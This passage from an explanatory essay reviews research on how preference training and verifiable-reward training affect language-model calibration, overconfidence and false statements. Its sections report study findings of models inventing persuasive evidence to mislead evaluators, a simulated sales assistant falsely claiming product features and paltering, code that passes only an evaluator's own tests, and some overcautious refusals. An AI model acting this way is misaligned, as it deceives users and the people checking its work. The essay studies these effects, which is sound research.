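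Temperature controls how extreme a model's probabilities are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives two options 97% and 3%, the odds are about 32 to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, they become 32^0.4, or 4 to 1, so the probabilities become 80% and 20%. The order of the options never changes. The repair suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's probabilities while preserving much of the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues point to another sign of this in earlier work at Anthropic, where RLHF models had gender bias scores very similar to those of a base model at a lower temperature.

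The preference for familiar text described earlier would have this effect. It raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, so if that power is 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 completely undoes the change.

The effects of other rewards are harder to undo. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores each answer with the reference model's probability that it is right. For a question with two possible answers, restoring an original probability of 60% takes a temperature of about 5.9, but restoring 95% takes about 4.1, so no single temperature restores both. With no KL penalty, both probabilities go to 100% and no temperature can recover the originals. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration beyond what a single temperature can repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating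 Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that a separate temperature for each token worked better than earlier methods, improving calibration by 10% to 50% on three benchmarks.

Changing the temperature doesn't eliminate overconfident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the models it tested still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at the maximum temperature.

### The probability of saying "yes"

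As mentioned earlier, Christiano explained GPT-4's plots by arguing that a model trained to earn rewards gives the more likely answer every time. A base model's probability of saying "yes" is an estimate of how likely "yes" is to come next, which can also be a good estimate of how likely "yes" is to be true. After RLHF, it is the probability that the model will choose "yes".

Suppose a model faces 100 claims, each with an 80% chance of being true as far as it can tell. Four ways of replying give these results:

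| Replies | Right out of 100 | Probability of saying "yes" minus share of claims that are true | Doubt the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to 80, "No" to 20 at random | 68 | 0 points | None |
| "Yes" every time | 80 | 20 points | None |
| "Probably yes" every time | 80 | 20 points | About the right amount |
| "Certainly yes" every time | 80 | 20 points | None, with a false claim of certainty |

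Only the first model is calibrated by the measure used for GPT-4, but it gives 12 more false answers than the others, all without a hedge. The other three look equally overconfident by that measure, although the confidence one of them expresses to readers almost exactly matches its accuracy.

Another participant in the online discussion replied that the two probabilities would have stayed equal if the reward had acted as a proper scoring rule on factual questions, given enough varied training data. In the 80% example, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes the probability of saying "yes" to 1, whereas the logarithmic score used in pretraining is best when that probability is 0.8. A developer could train with the logarithmic score and have the chatbot always output the likelier answer, which would keep both the accuracy and a usable probability. The participant conceded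 that losing the probability might do little harm if one could recover it by asking the model, but thought it useful to keep.

Christiano's explanation may also be incomplete. One reader of the plots pointed out that after post-training, GPT-4 was much better calibrated at probabilities between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. A simple preference for the more likely answer does not obviously explain this difference.

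### Calibration over meanings

For open questions, the probability of an exact string of words is a poor measure of confidence, because a model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

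More than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics covered models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of their size or whether they replied in a word or a sentence. This is surprising because nobody had trained them to be calibrated over the meanings of their answers.

According to the paper's explanation, a model that has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% right could reduce its training loss by making its most likely answer slightly less likely on those questions. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to reply. The argument depends on training with a proper scoring rule, which pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both use. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement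 learning with a program as the judge, but it doesn't rule calibration out.

Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing the base Mistral-7B model, a version trained with SFT, and a version trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is stronger evidence that preference optimisation harms calibration than GPT-4's plots, which compare a base model with one that has gone through all of post-training. It also shows that the change affects the answers and not just their wording.

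But confidence over meanings still measures what a model is likely to say. A DPO model that always gives its best guess will be poorly calibrated by this measure, even if it hedges every guess appropriately. Users can no longer detect its uncertainty by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answers differ.

Worse calibration can also mean underconfidence. When base models reasoned step by step about school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave a different answer, so a model might be right on nearly every question with confidence well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

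### Asking the model how sure it is

If preference training changes only what a model says, the model may still be able to report how likely its answer is to be true. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested this on chatbots trained with RLHF. It compared the models' stated confidence with the probability of each answer, estimated from ten sampled replies. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

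This fits Christiano's account, since the share of ten samples that give an answer estimates the model's probability of saying it. But the improvement depended on asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and it was weak for Claude 1 and Llama 2. Errors remained large on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The study also compared two measures of the same finished models, so it cannot show whether RLHF had improved or damaged their stated confidence.

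Later work on small models found the reverse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the ECE was 0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

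Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks who is speaking. Averaging their results over the six models gives these ECEs:

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
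|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

All four measures were less well calibrated after tuning, including those not based on token probabilities. Stated confidence was the worst calibrated, even in models that had received no preference training. Tuning here means all of post-training, so the table cannot show which stage worsened calibration. However, Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of verbal measures, and Leng and colleagues found that preference training sometimes improved the calibration of stated confidence.

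The large errors for stated confidence are also partly due to the test's design. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked for the model's confidence in it, so three of every four proposed answers were wrong. A model that always stated 90% would have an ECE of 0.65, even if it would have answered 90% of the questions correctly when choosing for itself.

### Answers presented as the model's own

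In the same study, the tuned models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own reply than in the identical answer from a user. The average difference on MMLU was 16 points in the probability they assigned to "true", 18 in the percentages they stated and 27 in the confidence they expressed in words. For GPT-5.2, a much larger commercial model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

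Some of this extra trust might be reasonable, because a model that normally gives its best guess could treat having given an answer as evidence for it. That inference would fail in the multiple-choice test, because the researchers had inserted the answers. But the pattern also appeared on open questions, which had no listed options, and calibration was still better when the answer seemed to come from the user.

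Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that this is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in the user's answers. It also doesn't necessarily come from preference training. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that their base models tended to find their own answers more plausible, and that the models judged an answer more accurately after seeing several alternatives. Asking for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues did, may help for the same reason.

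A model's internal activity can also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity. Stated confidence corresponded to a separate direction in that activity, almost unrelated to the accuracy signal. The researchers improved calibration by a factor of four to seven by reading the accuracy signal and adjusting the stated confidence to match. In these models, overconfidence came largely from stated confidence failing to reflect the accuracy signal.

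### Training a model to agree with mistakes

If rewarding a model for pleasing users destroyed its calibration, rewarding it for agreeing with false claims should do so quickly. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more.

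Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training, 0.099 after neutral fine-tuning on trivia and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. A difference as large as the one between the first and last figures would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Accuracy barely changed either. The paper also reports that, after a correction fitted once training was complete, the sycophantic model had a slightly higher ECE (0.042) than the neutral one (0.037), but a lower ECE than the original model (0.060).

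The null result does not show that such rewards are harmless. The training was short, and in two of three sampled prompts the model had already corrected the planted answer before training. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but also credits instruction tuning for its resistance, so it may already have had some preference training. Most importantly, the test measured only the probabilities of the letters A to D. The reward favoured confident wording, and the model could have learned to sound certain in conversation without any change in those probabilities.

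### What reaches the reader

GPT-4's plots, the Anthropic experiment and the Mistral comparison show that a model's probability of saying something had stopped being a good estimate of the probability that it was true. That matters to developers who use token probabilities to decide when a system should stop and ask for help, and to anyone who relies on agreement among repeated answers. But as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out, users and automated systems usually see only the text a model generates, and none of the three results shows that this text gave readers more false confidence.

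Readers can ask a model how confident it is, and some recent models state far too much confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100, its stated confidence averaged about 98, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other material.

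*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found a similar spread among 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random with calibrated confidence. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

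These tests show that models express false confidence to people, but without results from before preference training, they cannot show what caused it. Developers rarely publish such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Fable 5 went through preference training, as commercial chatbots usually do, its results are evidence against the idea that such training must leave a model's stated confidence badly wrong, though another stage of training may have corrected the problem.

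## Does preference training make false statements more common?

A model's confidence can change while its answers stay the same, so the calibration results do not show how often preference-trained models are wrong. Some studies that measure this report many more false statements after preference training, while others report far fewer. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which earlier model they used for comparison.

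### Counting errors

On a test of short factual questions, a model can be right, be wrong or abstain. The share of questions it gets wrong is

share of questions it attempts × share of its attempts that are wrong

Training that discourages "I don't know" makes a model attempt more questions. It often also raises the share of attempts that are wrong, because the extra attempts are on the questions the model knows least about. A few of those guesses will be right, so the model can answer more questions correctly and also hallucinate more.

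Kalai and colleagues give an example from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of this kind. The last column follows from the others:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. Per hundred questions, it gives 49 more wrong answers and two more right ones.

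OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning. This comparison cannot show whether preference optimisation helped, because the models also differ in pretraining, reasoning and the rest of their post-training.

Long answers complicate the count further. If one biography makes 10 claims, 3 of them false, and another makes 30 claims, 6 of them false, the second contains twice as many false claims but a smaller share of them (20% rather than 30%). The share matters to a reader deciding how far to trust any one sentence, but a reader who believes every claim will pick up more false beliefs from the second biography. Some studies record only whether an answer contains any error, which also puts longer answers at a disadvantage. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with 8 claims contains an error about 8% of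 the time, and an answer with 19 claims about 17% of the time.

### InstructGPT against two baselines

OpenAI's labellers looked for made-up content only in tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues stress the comparison with the base model, GPT-3, which made things up in 41% of its answers, against 21% for InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced the models, includes a figure for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone:

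| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The post's 17.2% for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, but both fall between the other two models' rates. So InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3 and more than twice as often as the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. The first is also rather unfair to GPT-3, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, because customers had written the prompts for models that follow instructions. SFT's advantage over RLHF is large in these figures, which combine all the model sizes, although a reader of Goldberg's essay had called it small.

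Longer answers may explain part of the rise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model wrote very short or degenerate replies in a separate test of toxic language, and a very short summary contains few details that could be made up. But if each claim had a constant 1% chance of error, answers would have to grow from about 8 claims to 19 for length to explain the whole difference.

The rise also cannot be due only to errors that people are unable to see. Labellers supplied these counts, so they could recognise made-up statements when OpenAI asked them to check for them. But they had ranked the training answers under instructions to put helpfulness first. This fits the current-practice reading of "inherently".

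The pattern reverses on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. SFT slightly lowered the score and RLHF doubled it. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, so its gain did not come only from declining to answer. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Raters may recognise many of these misconceptions immediately, but they have to check a summary against its source to find errors.

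RLHF also seems to have made InstructGPT more cautious. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the RLHF models tended to be truthful and uninformative rather than confidently wrong, and GPT-3 was worse at this. InstructGPT was sometimes too cautious, though. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

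A cautious tone does not guarantee a true answer. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer, but then added that "some experts" believe it helps the brain leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, which is again a fault in the data.

### Longer answers, more claims

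Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, followed Llama-2 70B through each stage of training. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and then applied DPO. The fine-tuned model, not people, scored the answers used for DPO on how well they followed instructions.

The researchers then asked each version for biographies of 183 people. They measured accuracy with FActScore, an automated method that splits a text into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. These are the averages per biography:

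| Model | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Llama-2 Chat, Meta's own version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

DPO made the biographies longer and added an average of 8.2 false claims and 3.5 correct ones to each. If the share of false claims had stayed at the SFT model's level, the extra claims would still have raised the average number of false claims from 26.8 to about 33.3. Roughly four fifths of the 8.2 increase therefore came from making more claims, and the rest from lower accuracy.

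SFT reduced accuracy more than DPO by both measures. It added 13.3 false claims and lowered the share of correct claims by 8.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for DPO. Anyone comparing only the base and final models would attribute to preference training an effect that came mostly from SFT. Llama-2 Chat's poor result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Lin and colleagues take it as a sign that commercial alignment may also encourage hallucination, but it reflects everything Meta did after pretraining, not only preference training.

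On two broader sets of factual prompts, DPO again increased the number of false claims, but the share of correct ones moved in different directions:

| Test | False claims, SFT → DPO | Correct claims, SFT → DPO | Share correct, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 26.8 → 35.0 | 21.1 → 24.6 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| 241 factual instructions (Alpaca Fact) | 29.0 → 34.6 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
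| 141 knowledge-heavy prompts (FAVA) | 25.8 → 26.8 | 21.2 → 28.1 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The kind of question seems to matter. False claims made up 70% of the net increase in claims in the biographies, but only 13% on the FAVA prompts, where the longer answers mostly benefited the reader.

Lin and colleagues attribute the rise in false claims to a reward that favours long, detailed answers. After DPO, answers were between 22% and 69% longer, depending on the test. If a model keeps adding detail after it runs out of facts, a judge's preference for detail is enough to cause hallucination, even if the judge does not dislike doubt.

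### More approval without more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used two tasks in which neither length nor abstention could affect the count. In the first, Llama-2 7B answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew whether each answer was right or wrong, and they compared each model after SFT with the same model after reinforcement learning.

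For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward imitated a hurried reviewer by checking only whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with the human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

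The evaluators were 35 people hired for their reading experience, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, with ten minutes per program. They received more money for correct verdicts. In all three set-ups, the models' correctness barely improved, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
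|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Preference training did not make wrong answers more common here, but it made people more likely to believe them. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong both before and after training. At the Chatbot Arena rates, readers would accept about 23 of those wrong answers before training and 35 afterwards, an increase of about half.

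The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the version trained with RLHF did so more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The count covered only the final choice between two options, so it would have missed any increase in false claims within the arguments. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's code.

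These results also affect how far to trust other studies. A developer who relied on human approval would have concluded that the programming model had improved by 14 points. InstructGPT's hallucination figures also came from human labellers. If RLHF made InstructGPT's fabrications harder to spot, the true gap between it and the SFT model was wider than OpenAI reported.

Comparing two points in training can also hide changes between them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a common pattern in which optimising an imperfect reward first improves the quality developers want and then reduces it. If correctness has barely changed by the end, it could have risen early and then fallen.

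### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

The largest increase in false statements comes from a simulated shop. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model acts as a sales assistant for a customer who wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The customer can see only the prices. The researchers took the cheapest of three products and varied what the assistant's own data said about the feature, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model then classified what the assistant had claimed:

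| Assistant's data on the feature | Claimed it was present, before → after | Expressed uncertainty, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Not given | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

If we count every definite claim that the data did not support, including false denials, the average across the three conditions rose from about 18% to 53%.

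Part of this increase is the abstention effect. Before training, the assistant usually admitted when the data did not mention the feature, but afterwards it almost never did. Fewer abstentions can't fully explain the last row, though, where the assistant had been told that the feature was absent. Correct denials there fell from 61.9% to 25.8%, and about two thirds of the new false claims replaced a correct "no" rather than an expression of doubt.

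Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used its token probabilities as a measure of what it believed. Their "Bullshit Index" is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the customer. An honest model and a consistent liar both score near 0, because the claims of both depend on what they believe. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had not become confused about the products so much as uncommitted to reporting what it knew. This is close to what DeVilling predicted, with measurements to support it.

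However, the shop is nearly a worst case. A customer who sees only prices cannot catch a false claim about a screen, so d in the earlier worked model is close to zero. The reward for immediate satisfaction also does not account for what the customer discovers after buying. Under these conditions, the model predicts that asserting is always the higher-reward choice, and the assistant behaved as predicted. More than 80% of its replies earned the top satisfaction rating.

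The same kind of training had weaker effects outside the shop. Unverified claims increased by about 9% across 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistant roles, and by about 4% on political questions. These figures are also less reliable than the shop results, because a language model applied the labels, and people who tried to apply them agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement).

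Liang and colleagues also count some true statements as bullshit. Their category of paltering covers true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after RLHF, slightly more than unverified claims did, and became the category that did the most harm to customers' decisions. Vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases" increased by 26.8%. Researchers who counted only false statements would miss the harm from paltering, and they could mistake the vague qualifiers for honesty if they counted hedges.

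### Preferring the more accurate answer

Preference training can also target factual accuracy directly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several biographies of the same person, scored each one for accuracy, and treated the more accurate of any two as the preferred answer. They then trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO. They automated the fact-checking because doing it by hand would have taken about nine minutes per biography.

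They tried two ways of scoring. One used FActScore to check claims against Wikipedia. The other needed no source of truth. It turned each claim into a question, asked a language model that question 20 times and took the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. After training on 296 people and 150 medical conditions, they tested Llama-2 7B on other people and other conditions:

| Model | False claims per biography | Share correct | False claims per medical answer | Share correct |
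|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.19 | 70.1% | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2 Chat (RLHF) | 6.41 | 74.8% | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 2.00 | 89.5% | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| DPO, agreement scores | 2.06 | 84.6% | 4.80 | 70.4% |

Training with the Wikipedia scores reduced the number of false claims per biography by more than 60%. The number of correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1, so the biographies had not become shorter. With the agreement scores, the model made fewer claims overall, which accounted for about two fifths of the drop in false claims.

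Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to grade the results, so the model might have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. To test for this, they had people check answers from a similarly trained Llama-1 model against Wikipedia. The checkers found that the share of correct claims rose from 58.2% to 84.6% in biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% in medical answers.

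This is strong evidence against the strict claim that preference optimisation makes false statements more common whatever the preferences reward. Standard DPO, trained only on comparisons, made false statements much rarer. It also improved Llama-2 Chat, which had already been through RLHF. Training on preferences based on the Wikipedia scores reduced that model's false claims per biography from 6.41 to 4.06 and slightly increased its correct claims.

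The comparison between SFT and ordinary RLHF in this table is harder to interpret. Llama-2 Chat made more false claims per biography than the SFT model, but a larger share of its claims were correct. In Lin and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 Chat did worse than SFT on both measures. But the two studies used different SFT baselines. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on a language model's answers to the same kinds of question, while Lin and colleagues used people's answers to varied instructions. Neither baseline was the model Meta started RLHF from, so these comparisons don't show what RLHF did to Llama-2 Chat.

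Developers of models that answer questions about images have also used preference pairs to reduce claims the image does not support. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, describe several of these methods and warn that a model trained this way can become more accurate but stay badly calibrated.

### When the better answer teaches the wrong lesson

Training a model to prefer more accurate answers is not always enough to make it more accurate. In a smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues gave one copy of the model access to retrieved documents. In the biographies it wrote, 55.4% of the claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without the documents. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the biographies written with documents over those written without them.

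The model became much less accurate after DPO, even though the preferred answers were more accurate on average than the rejected ones. False claims per biography rose from 23.7 after SFT to 34.9 after DPO, and the share of correct claims fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. When the researchers instead sampled both answers in each pair from the model without documents and used FActScore to pick the better one, the share of correct claims rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

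They attribute this to facts in the retrieved documents that the model had never learned. Schulman and Goldberg found the same fault in imitation, but here it appears in preference training, even though the signal favoured truth. A judge who can detect errors is therefore not a complete remedy, because it also matters whether the preferred answers contain only things the model could know.

Training for accuracy alone also had a drawback. When Lin and colleagues applied DPO to the 70-billion-parameter model with only factual pairs, false claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 23.9, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard DPO model on general instructions. Their full method combined factual pairs with those used in standard DPO and changed the SFT stage, using the base model's own answers for factual questions and human answers for the rest. The resulting model won 51.2%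 of the comparisons. It made 28.5 false claims per biography, compared with 35.0 for the standard DPO model, and slightly more correct ones.

Much of the improvement came from giving shorter answers about unfamiliar subjects. The model probably had little information about Marianne McAndrew. When asked for her biography, the version trained with standard DPO wrote a detailed account full of errors, while the version trained with the full method gave a fairly short answer. Both versions wrote long, mostly accurate answers about Ji Sung, a more familiar name.

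## What happens when the reward is changed

Researchers can test which part of training leads a model to state guesses as fact by changing one part and keeping the rest. Some have kept reinforcement learning but used a reward that isn't based on preferences. Others have changed the reward so that admitting uncertainty scores higher than stating a guess as fact.

### Overconfidence without preferences

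In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and nobody compares answers, so human raters' dislike of hedging cannot enter the reward. If that dislike were the only cause of overconfidence, RLVR would not make models more overconfident.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with GRPO. This algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Accuracy rose too, which can lower the ECE even while a model grows more certain of its mistakes. The researchers therefore also measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in only those groups of answers where confidence was too high. These are the averages over five mathematics tests:

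| Model | Confidence measured | Accuracy | ECE | Gap where overconfident | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After RLVR | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Before RLVR | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| After RLVR | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(By the paper's formula, the gap could never exceed the ECE. The figures presumably average over only the answers in the overconfident groups.)

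Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered the overall expected calibration error when confidence was measured by token probability, but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy where the model was overconfident. That gap shrank for the model's stated confidence, but its AUROC fell almost to 0.5, so it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training, so earlier preference training might have influenced it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* avoids this problem by starting from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes removed the paragraphs it needed. RLVR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other tests, accuracy barely changed, but the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

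Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, suggests that the base model was about 93% confident and the RLVR model 100% confident on HotpotQA and the other tests. The RLVR model's AUROC was exactly 0.50, as expected if it always claimed certainty.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, used GRPO to train two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher average token probability to a right answer than to a wrong answer to the same problem. This share fell steadily as accuracy rose. For the larger model, it ended at 0.54 on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where chance would give 0.5. The model's probabilities had therefore become a poor guide to its errors, though this measure concerns ranking and does not show that the model was overconfident overall.

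### Why marking answers right or wrong has this effect

As explained earlier, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes a model's probabilities to extremes. Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty then spreads. A network's output changes gradually as its input changes, so the model stays nearly certain on new problems that resemble the training problems, even when its answer no longer fits. (Their proof says the best policy settles on a single right answer. Any mixture of right answers would score equally well, but the argument needs only the exclusion of wrong ones.)

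Wang and colleagues instead blame the way GRPO treats pairs of answers. Let t be a right answer's average log probability minus that of a wrong answer to the same problem. To a first approximation, GRPO trains the model to increase the average of t, so a large gain on one pair can outweigh a loss on another. If t rises from 2 to 5 for one pair and falls from 0.5 to −1 for another, the average rises from 1.25 to 2, even though the wrong answer in the second pair now has a higher average log probability than the right one.

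They replaced this objective with the loss

log(1 + exp(−t/τ))

which gains little from pairs that are already far apart. The constant τ sets how quickly the gains fade. With τ at 1, the change in the example would raise the average loss from 0.30 to 0.66, so training would resist it. On AIME 2025, the new loss, along with a filter for misleading training examples, raised the ranking score from 0.54 to 0.79 for the larger model and from 0.63 to 0.78 for the smaller one. Accuracy was about the same as with GRPO, or better. The models still learned from a program's verdicts, so the damage came from how GRPO used those verdicts.

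### Fewer admissions of ignorance

RLVR also changes how models respond to questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on solvable mathematics problems. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a missing or contradictory condition, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards. After training, all four models declined less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

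The pattern extends beyond mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but the models often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

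In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Averaged over four sets of factual questions, abstentions fell from 14.8% to zero. Right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7% and wrong ones from 53.1% to 63.3%, or about two extra wrong answers for every extra right one.

Hallucination and overconfidence can therefore arise without preference training, since a reward that gives no credit for admitting doubt is enough to produce them. Preference training can still add to the problem in its own way. When a chatbot has gone through both kinds of training, its overconfidence is weak evidence that either one caused it.

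### An honest reward that training distorts

Even a reward that favours honesty can produce an overconfident model. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that this division can remove the incentive to report honest probabilities that a proper scoring rule provides.

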